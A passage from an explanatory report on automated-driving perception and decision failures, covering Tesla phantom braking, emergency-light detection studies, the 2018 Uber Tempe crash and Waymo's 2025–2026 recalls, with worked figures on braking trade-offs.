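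Zero rejections in this test does not show that the check would accept every real sign. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, a true error rate of one in 5,000 would have had about a 36 per cent chance of producing no errors. The real signs also came from night drives around city streets. A check on context might reject a stop sign held by a road worker because it is in an unusual place, and the car would then miss a genuine instruction to stop.

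Depth is also a weaker cue for signs than for people. A real pedestrian's three-dimensional body distinguishes them from a projection, but a real stop sign is nearly as flat as a picture of one.

### Flashing lights on a real vehicle

Light can also make a detector miss a real object. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) studied how a detector's scores change when a car turns on emergency lights. The study started from 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles.

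Researchers filmed a car fitted with red and blue lights through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, then ran four public detectors on the video. The scores for "car" stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but rose and fell repeatedly with them on, and the scores from three of the detectors fell below 0.4 at times. One detector scored the car at 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. A person would see a car in both frames and would treat the flashing lights as a reason to slow down.

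The effect appeared with cameras from seven driver-assistance products and a phone, and it was worse in the dark. One detector's lowest score for a car with flashing lights was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. In a separate test with blue lights, the scores rose and fell in time with the lights, about 1.3 times a second.

Three common trackers did not fill the gaps left by the lost detections. The timing of the lights may be one reason. At 30 frames a second, one cycle of the lights lasts about 23 frames. If the score stays below the threshold for 40 per cent of the cycle, the detector misses the car in nine consecutive frames, which was enough to end the track in the stopped-car scenario described earlier.

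Feldman and colleagues did not have Tesla's own detector, so they can't say that this caused the crashes, and they note that driver distraction had already been identified as a primary cause. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws. But police cars with their lights on are an ordinary part of traffic, so a detector can encounter flashing lights without any attacker being involved.

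### Tesla's phantom braking

Drivers have also reported their cars braking for no visible reason on ordinary roads. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) summarises a four-year investigation of about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It covered braking while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. Full Self-Driving is Tesla's more extensive driver-assistance option, and the driver must still supervise it.

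NHTSA had received 314 complaints when it opened the investigation in February 2022 and 1,182 by the time it closed it on 29 June 2026. Adding Tesla's records and removing duplicates brought the total to about 25,900. Typically, a car traveling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

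Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. A detector could plausibly mistake a dark shape for an obstacle, but the complaints are not enough to show that this happened. People often use cruise control on open roads in good weather, and sunny roads nearly always have shadows, so a driver who looks for a cause after the car brakes will probably find a shadow even if it wasn't the cause.

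The number of reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking, and Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) attributes the drop to them. NHTSA lists both but doesn't claim that the updates caused the drop. It also notes that complaints tended to come around the time of recalls and news stories, so some of the drop may be due to less publicity. Still, the drop is large enough that the braking has probably become much less common in these cars.

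NHTSA closed the case because it found a low demonstrated hazard, but said the closure did not mean that no defect exists. It has also investigated the opposite error. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million Teslas and examines whether Full Self-Driving detects when it can't see well enough and warns the driver. NHTSA closed that preliminary evaluation in March 2026, but this does not by itself clear the cars, because the agency also closes a preliminary evaluation when it moves to a deeper investigation.

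### The moon and the billboard

Some of the best-known mistakes have much weaker evidence behind them. Writing for Business Insider in 2021, Levin, in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, collected three that rest only on owners' videos and accounts:

- A Tesla on a highway repeatedly displayed a low yellow moon as a yellow traffic light. The owner wrote that the car kept wanting to slow down.
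- Another car always came to a full stop at the same place on a road, where a billboard included a picture of a stop sign.
- A third began to slow down on a 40 mph road for a Burger King sign, then carried on.

The AI Incident Database also lists the moon case, but its entry relies on the owner's post and press coverage, so it adds no independent confirmation. The videos are fairly convincing evidence of what appeared on the dashboard, but weaker evidence of why the car slowed, since nobody outside Tesla could examine its records. The billboard is the strongest candidate for a real cause, because the car stopped there every time. Covering the picture and driving past again would have been a simple test.

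These videos show software from 2020 and 2021, so they are poor evidence of how a Tesla behaves in 2026. False detections still occur in the industry, though. In the tests by Ma and colleagues in 2025, two commercial cars displayed road signs that were not there.

### False stops and missed hazards

Levin suggests it is arguably safer for a car to recognise too many stop signs and traffic lights than too few. Whether this is right depends on how many false stops the car makes for each hazard it would otherwise miss.

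In an invented example, a self-driving car encounters 10,000 road scenes, 100 of which contain a real hazard. The car brakes whenever its hazard score reaches a set threshold.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present, car brakes | 90 | 98 |
| Hazard present, car does not brake | 10 | 2 |
| No hazard, car brakes | 20 | 200 |
| No hazard, car keeps going | 9,880 | 9,700 |

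Lowering the threshold prevents eight missed hazards and adds 180 false stops, or 22.5 false stops for each miss prevented. It is worth doing only if a missed hazard is, on average, more than 22.5 times as harmful as a false stop, which is probably true when the hazard is a pedestrian in a quiet street.

Now suppose the same system is on a motorway, where only 10 of the 10,000 scenes contain a hazard. The lower threshold prevents 0.8 misses on average and adds about 182 false stops, or about 227 false stops for each miss prevented. Each false stop is also more dangerous, because the traffic behind is moving faster. A threshold that makes sense in town may therefore be a bad choice on a motorway.

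The threshold also affects what passengers learn about the car. At a threshold of 0.7, 20 of the 110 braking events are false, or 18 per cent. At 0.4, 200 of 298 are false, or 67 per cent. A passenger in a car with the lower threshold would find that two out of three stops had no good reason, and might start pressing the accelerator by habit, which would be dangerous when the car did have a good reason to stop.

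Designers can also reduce false stops by requiring several detections in a row, or by making the car wait before it brakes hard, as Uber did in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. Both methods delay braking when the hazard is real.

### The danger of a needless stop

A false stop is dangerous mainly because of the vehicle behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 65 mph, one second apart, and can brake equally hard. If the first brakes to a standstill, the second needs the same braking distance, so it avoids a collision only if its driver reacts within one second. Some drivers take longer and would hit the car in front, especially if they could see no reason for it to stop.

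The braking in the typical Tesla complaint was less severe. If the car in front loses 20 mph over two seconds and then holds its speed, a driver one second behind has a little over four seconds before the gap closes. This helps explain why NHTSA received so many complaints but identified no collisions.

In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Zoox after two motorcyclists ran into its test cars, which had braked suddenly in daylight. The agency eventually found that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles and said the software might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), the cars could brake this way when, for example, a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approached quickly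 from behind. In the second case, hard braking makes the predicted collision more likely.

A car that stops on a fast road is in even more danger. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that had come to a complete stop on freeways before the impacts. These stops should not be counted as phantom braking unless the cause is known, because a driver-assistance system may also stop a car for other reasons, such as an unresponsive driver.

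### Whether more sensors solve the problem

People often argue that phantom braking is a camera problem that lidar or radar would fix, and for some phantoms this is a good argument. A shadow or a projected pedestrian has no body, so lidar would measure only the road surface. The Tesla investigation also offers some support, since NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

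The Model X that braked for a projected pedestrian had radar as well as a camera. An extra sensor prevents a false stop only if the software can use its data to reject what the camera detects, but the software can then also reject correct detections.

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5 per cent of hazards and raise a false alarm in 2 per cent of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a hazard, it misses only 0.25 per cent of hazards, but its false stops rise to about 4 per cent. If it brakes only when both report one, false stops fall to 0.04 per cent, but missed hazards rise to 9.75 per cent. A designer can do better than both rules by combining graded scores, so that a strong lidar signal makes up for a doubtful camera image. Even with independent errors, which are the best case for extra sensors, the designer must still choose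 the combined score at which the car brakes.

Sensors also fail in their own ways. Feldman and colleagues list as an open question why the radar on the Teslas that crashed did not detect the parked emergency vehicles. One common explanation is that designers make radar software discount stationary objects when the car is moving fast, because bridges and roadside signs would otherwise cause constant false alarms.

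Lidar helps less with a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, because the billboard is a solid object and only the camera can read what is on it. A stored map could show that no stop sign belongs there, but it would also count against a temporary sign that roadworkers put up that morning. Depth measurements would not have fixed the fault Zoox described, because the cyclists and motorcyclists were real and the software wrongly predicted where they would go.

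## The Tempe crash and the pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a prototype driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Like the Zoox software, it detected a real person and wrongly predicted where she would go, but here the error kept the car from braking.

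The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the error in unusual detail because Uber gave it the car's records of every label and predicted path. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software worked.

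### From detection to impact

Herzberg was walking from the central median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand side of the road. There was no crosswalk. The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes, travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. In the table, "static" means the software expected her to stay where she was.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Planner's response |
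|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static, outside the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static, outside the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static, outside the car's path | None |
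| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar. The safety driver took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

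The plan at 1.5 seconds would have been reasonable if Herzberg had been standing still, but she was walking to the right. The car was planning to pass her on the side she was moving towards, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

The car had begun to slow slightly before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. Someone in the car who noticed both Herzberg and the slowing could easily have assumed that the car was slowing for her.

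### How a new label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and a *goal*, meaning what an object with its label would normally do. The software usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and assumed the object would stay where it was.

When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Calculating a speed requires at least two positions, so after each change the software treated Herzberg as stationary. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software collected new positions and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It switched between these two wrong predictions, and neither put her in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact.

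Her earlier positions contained enough information to predict the collision. At 5.6 seconds she was about 3 metres from the edge of the median. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from the median, judging by the lane widths that NTSB gives. She had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 metres per second, which is a brisk walk. At that speed, 3.9 seconds later she would be

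6 + 1.8 × 3.9 ≈ 13 metres

from the median. The car's lane ran from about 10 to 14 metres. The same calculation has her entering that lane about 1.6 seconds before impact, which fits the car's own record that she was partly in it at 1.5 seconds. Real sensor readings are noisier than these figures, but a simple straight-line prediction would have served much better than the one the software made.

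Keeping the history might not have been enough, because the software also never gave a pedestrian away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, people who cross away from a crosswalk. However, the software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed if it kept detecting them as a pedestrian.

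The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this partly to the missing crosswalk, but the same investigation found that the software could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks. The missing crosswalk therefore explains why the software predicted the wrong path better than it explains the wrong label. A person walking beside a bicycle, seen from the side, may have been an unusual shape for the classifier, but the investigation did not establish this.

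### What a person would have seen

A driver can see that something is crossing the road and brake for it before working out whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian. If they first take it for a cyclist and then realise that it is someone pushing a bicycle, they still remember which way it was going.

Six experiments in *Space and time, not surface features, guide object persistence* found that the visual system readily uses location over time to treat something as the same object from one moment to the next, but not features such as colour and shape. The experiments were not about driving at night, but they fit the everyday experience of easily following something before knowing what it is. Uber's software did nearly the opposite, treating Herzberg as a new object when its label for her changed.

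The street lighting was good enough for a driver to see Herzberg. Four nights later, the police put an officer in dark clothes at the crash site with a bicycle, and another officer drove the same car towards the site. The driver could see the officer with the bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres). This was an easier test than the real drive, because the car was moving at 5 mph and the driver presumably knew what to look for. In video from the night of the crash, Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found the visibility considerably better than in the recording.

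Human drivers also hit pedestrians in conditions like these. Bruce Landsberg, NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the final report that nearly 75 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70 per cent happen between junctions. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which NTSB thought might explain why she crossed in front of an approaching car. A human driver might not have looked, or might have looked too late, but would be very unlikely to watch her cross two lanes and conclude several times that she was standing still.

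### The second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would be in the car's path, but the planner held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called *action suppression*, for cases where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began.

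Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The delay involved the same trade-off between false stops and missed hazards, and Uber had some grounds for concern. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

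If the hazard was still there after one second, the system would brake up to its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

The distances show how much time the car had already lost. At a steady 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, it covers

19.2 × 5.6 ≈ 108 metres

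between the first detection and the impact, and

19.2 × 1.2 ≈ 23 metres

after recognising the emergency. To stop at a constant 0.7 g, it needs

19.2² ÷ (2 × 6.87) ≈ 27 metres.

When the car first detected Herzberg, it had four times the distance it needed to stop. By the time it recognised the danger, it was about 4 metres too close to stop in time, and at the end of the delay it was about 4 metres away from her.

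The 27-metre figure assumes that the brakes reach 0.7 g instantly. Under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, reaching 0.7 g would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. The next table shows the estimated effect of removing the delay and braking from 1.2 seconds before impact. It starts from the same steady 43 mph and ignores any lag in the brakes themselves.

| Braking | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
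|---|---|
| Up to 0.7 g, at the build-up limit Uber used in March 2018 | 34 mph |
| Up to 0.7 g, at the faster build-up limit Uber adopted later | 22 mph |
| 0.7 g immediately | 16 mph |
| 0.92 g immediately, the car's measured capability on that road | Stops 2 to 3 metres short |

Removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 to about 34 mph. Harder braking could have made a big difference, partly because a slower car would have given Herzberg more time to get out of its way.

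An earlier correct prediction would have helped even more. At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that a "bicycle" would travel along the left lane, the car was about 48 metres away. It could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either of Uber's limits. The planner would not have classed this as an emergency, so the delay would not have applied.

### The safety driver and the company

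The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

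She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. By then the car was too close to stop even with full braking. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed that she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes.

An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB concluded that such a driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Investigators did not assume that the driver would have noticed her as early as the radar did, because the car was still coming out of a curve when the radar detected her. It reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site.

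That estimate looks cautious. The investigators seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes from the time left before impact. But a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed, and this one needed only about 21 metres to stop. Based on stopping distance alone, the driver had roughly 2.7 seconds to start braking after the curve, or 4.3 from the first radar detection. Even a driver who took two seconds to react could have stopped in time, although few drivers reach full braking at once.

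The safety driver had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. People are bad at supervising a system that rarely fails, because they have little reason to stay alert. The NTSB calls this inattention *automation complacency* and notes that people get worse at spotting failures as failures become rarer. Her trust was poorly calibrated because she had learned from experience that the car usually coped, but not that it could lose track of a pedestrian's movement.

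While the car was moving, its tablet showed the driver the route and progress, but not the labels or predicted paths of nearby objects. The car's only warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. A driver watching the road could have seen Herzberg, but would have had to work out from the lack of braking that the car's label or predicted path for her was wrong.

Uber relied heavily on this one person for safety. Its test cars had carried two operators until autumn 2017, when the company gave both jobs to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers before the crash. Uber knew that phones were a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others.

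The company also had no safety division or formal safety plan. Uber said in a statement, which Beene and Levin reported, that it did have safety policies and procedures. The NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. These features might have saved Herzberg. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

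Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

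### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with revised software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 metres per second cubed to 20. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in the car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

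Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the company, this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided the crash.

This is believable, since even the old sensor data was enough to predict the collision. But it is Uber's own test of one crash whose outcome its engineers already knew, and it does not show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car braking at 0.7 g can stop in about 9 metres, so a planner can wait much longer before it needs to brake hard.

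The crash involved a 2018 prototype, and newer trackers can keep an object's history through at least some label changes. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, part of an open-source driving system, runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model on the same object at the same time, so the track can continue if the label switches from one to the other. By default it also estimates the speed of unknown objects, but it outputs that speed only if a developer turns the option on.

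Even this design might not have kept a single track of Herzberg. Autoware's default settings appear to allow a track to continue only when the old and new labels belong to the same group. One group contains cars and larger vehicles, another contains pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, and a third contains only unknown objects. Herzberg's labels moved between all three groups.

Developers restrict these matches for a good reason. When someone steps out from behind a parked car, a tracker that ignores labels could join the person to the car's track and treat them as stationary, at least for a moment. To avoid both errors, the tracker has to use position and movement to judge whether a new label means a new object or a better guess about the same one.

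## Waymo's recalls over floods, closed lanes, school buses and police signals

From December 2025 to November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls with NHTSA over robotaxis that started moving again too soon or drove onto flooded or closed roads. Waymo owns the whole fleet and can update the software itself or restrict where the cars drive, so no cars went back to a garage for these recalls.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
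|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | New software by 17 November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing whether it was adequate |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive; final remedy still in development in May |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | New software by 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
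| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | New software by 6 November 2026 |

These totals mostly count the same cars more than once. They also give the number of cars running the software, not the number that made a mistake, and the flood recall followed an incident with a single car. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, mentions a press report of 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls, but that figure probably came from the June recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for each of the November recalls.

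A car can get a required stop wrong in three ways. It may fail to recognise the cue, such as a sign or a flashing light. It may recognise the cue but give more weight to another goal. Or it may slow down or stop, but then drive on too soon. These faults can look the same to a passenger, but the first needs better recognition, the second needs different priorities, and the third needs a better rule for when to end a stop.

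The recall report form has a space for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, so the evidence about causes comes from the company's descriptions of the defects and events.

### Slowing for a flood and driving in

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told the regulator that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather, and that nobody was hurt.

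The system detected the water and slowed, but still drove in, so the failure was in the decision. Slowing would have helped only if the car had used the extra time to stop, because a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed.

Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", where a stopped car is in more danger from the traffic behind. The planner may have continued because it rated that danger higher than the danger from the water. It may also have had a poor estimate of the depth, in which case perception contributed to the bad decision. The filing shows that the car detected the flood, but it doesn't give the depth estimate or explain why the planner continued.

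People also make this mistake, driving into floods after seeing the water and misjudging it. The car's braking could mislead an onlooker, because anyone who saw it would have expected the car to stop.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. These restrictions make the bad decision less likely but do not correct it. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the notice in May.

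### School buses and the goal of getting out of the way

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

The cars had detected that they needed to yield. But Waymo also designs its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software sometimes determined that a yielding car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path instead of staying stopped.

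The system already had this goal, but the problem began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how it predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system wrongly classified itself as blocking a priority vehicle. A change in one part of the software had therefore reversed a decision about stopping, although the scene was the same.

The car was leaving to get out of the bus's way, but almost nobody would guess that. A passenger would probably assume that it had not recognised the flashing lights. A school bus symbol on the screen would make the behaviour more confusing, because it would show that the car had detected the bus but not why it was leaving.

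Waymo had the records it needed to find the cause. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in illegal passes, and Waymo updated the software in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

This fault probably does not explain every illegal pass. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release had another cause. NHTSA opened its first investigation that October, over a car that approached a bus from a side street on the bus's right and passed in front of it. Stop arms are on the left of a bus, so the bus may have blocked the car's view of the arm. But a crossing arm was also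 extended at the front, and the investigators' opening letter does not establish what the system recognised.

### The remote assistant who answered "No"

In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after they got the new software. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a letter in which the school district listed 19 incidents. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents.

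BGR reports at least five incidents after the fix, while CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company refused.

One of the later cases involved *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere helps a car interpret an uncertain situation. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. At 7:55 on the clear morning of 12 January, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its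 stop arms were still out.

The car had stopped correctly and identified the right question. The stop then failed because the human assistant made a mistake, which the change to the software's priorities could not have prevented. Land Line doesn't report why the assistant was wrong, or how strongly the car's sensors indicated that the signals were on.

Even a reliable assistant's answer should not always settle such a question. Suppose that the car's sensors indicate a 90 per cent chance that the signals are active, and that assistants are right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the sensors. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are on 900 times, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them. The signals are off the other 100 times, and assistants correctly answer "No" in 98. About 16 per cent of the "No" answers are therefore wrong. Since waiting causes only a short delay, the car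 should stay where it is and ask again.

The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo, and people were presumably driving the other five. The case still shows how hard it can be to guess the cause of an error. A bystander would probably have blamed the car's sensors and could not have known that a person in Michigan had told it to go.

Lung and Carlson (2026) explain in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the NTSB can recommend changes but cannot enforce them. Its investigation was still open in March, when Land Line reported the findings.

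On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the school-bus recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that "a majority" of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier evaluation took place after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished updating the cars. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

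Both statements could be true, and neither shows how well the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. If there had been 20 passes in those two months and 30 over the next ten, 60 per cent would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. The review has not reached a finding.

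### An officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and the car stopped at the line. Cross traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. When the junction appeared clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle. *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian article on the recall from TecnoAndroid, gives this account and concludes that the system kept no memory of the officer's gesture.

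That conclusion is plausible, but the events also fit other designs. The system might have stored the gesture but treated it as out of date after a few seconds, or it might have overridden the gesture because the junction looked clear. The car clearly recognised the signal but did not stay stopped.

A car's memory is easier to design for stop signs than for police signals. The commercial cars that stored a stop sign after a single detection could rely on the sign staying in place and keeping its meaning. An officer's signal lasts only until the officer changes it or leaves. The car has to store a signal to stop for long enough that it doesn't drive into the junction too soon, but if it never deletes the signal, it could keep waiting after the officer has left.

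A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there behind a passing lorry, and would know that an officer may be able to see traffic the driver can't. In this case, an obstacle hid the other vehicle from the car, so the car most needed the officer's signal when it stopped acting on it.

Waymo began sending out new software in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. It filed the recall on 19 November. TecnoAndroid attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how the cars should handle manual traffic control.

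### Ramp signs, cones and closed lanes

The freeway recall of June 2026 covers two groups of events that may have had different causes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, Waymo says, the car "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into a planned construction zone. Waymo doesn't explain in the filing whether the cars missed the signs entirely or detected them and misread them.

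On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributes this to the system wrongly prioritising other freeway hazards "and/or" not recognising the construction zone. Some cars may therefore have recognised the zone but entered it to avoid another hazard, while others may not have recognised it. Both faults may also have occurred together.

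A person sees a row of cones as a line that means "keep out", even if a car could fit between them. A system could detect every cone correctly and still treat the spaces as gaps to drive through. The filing does not establish that this happened.

Waymo could probably distinguish between the explanations using its own recordings. Engineers could check whether the system had registered a construction zone before the car crossed the cones. They could also replay the drive in simulation without the other hazard, and if the car then stayed in its lane, the hazard had influenced the decision. A passenger doesn't have the recordings and can't replay the drive.

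The June software addressed both possible faults. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the software by 29 June.

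The problem came back in the autumn despite the repair. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. Waymo has not made clear whether the remaining fault is in recognition or in priorities. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* quotes the company's description of the cause, "unusual circumstances", which could refer to either.

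Another Waymo tried to pass a police car that was holding back traffic on a California freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The officer was running a traffic break, which means weaving slowly across the lanes with the patrol car's lights on so that nobody overtakes. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind because an officer swerving with lights on clearly didn't want to be passed.

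The Waymo probably detected the patrol car, since it steered around it. It may not have recognised that the weaving and the lights together meant "stay behind", or it may have recognised this but still prioritised making progress. Which of these happened can't be determined from video of the manoeuvre.

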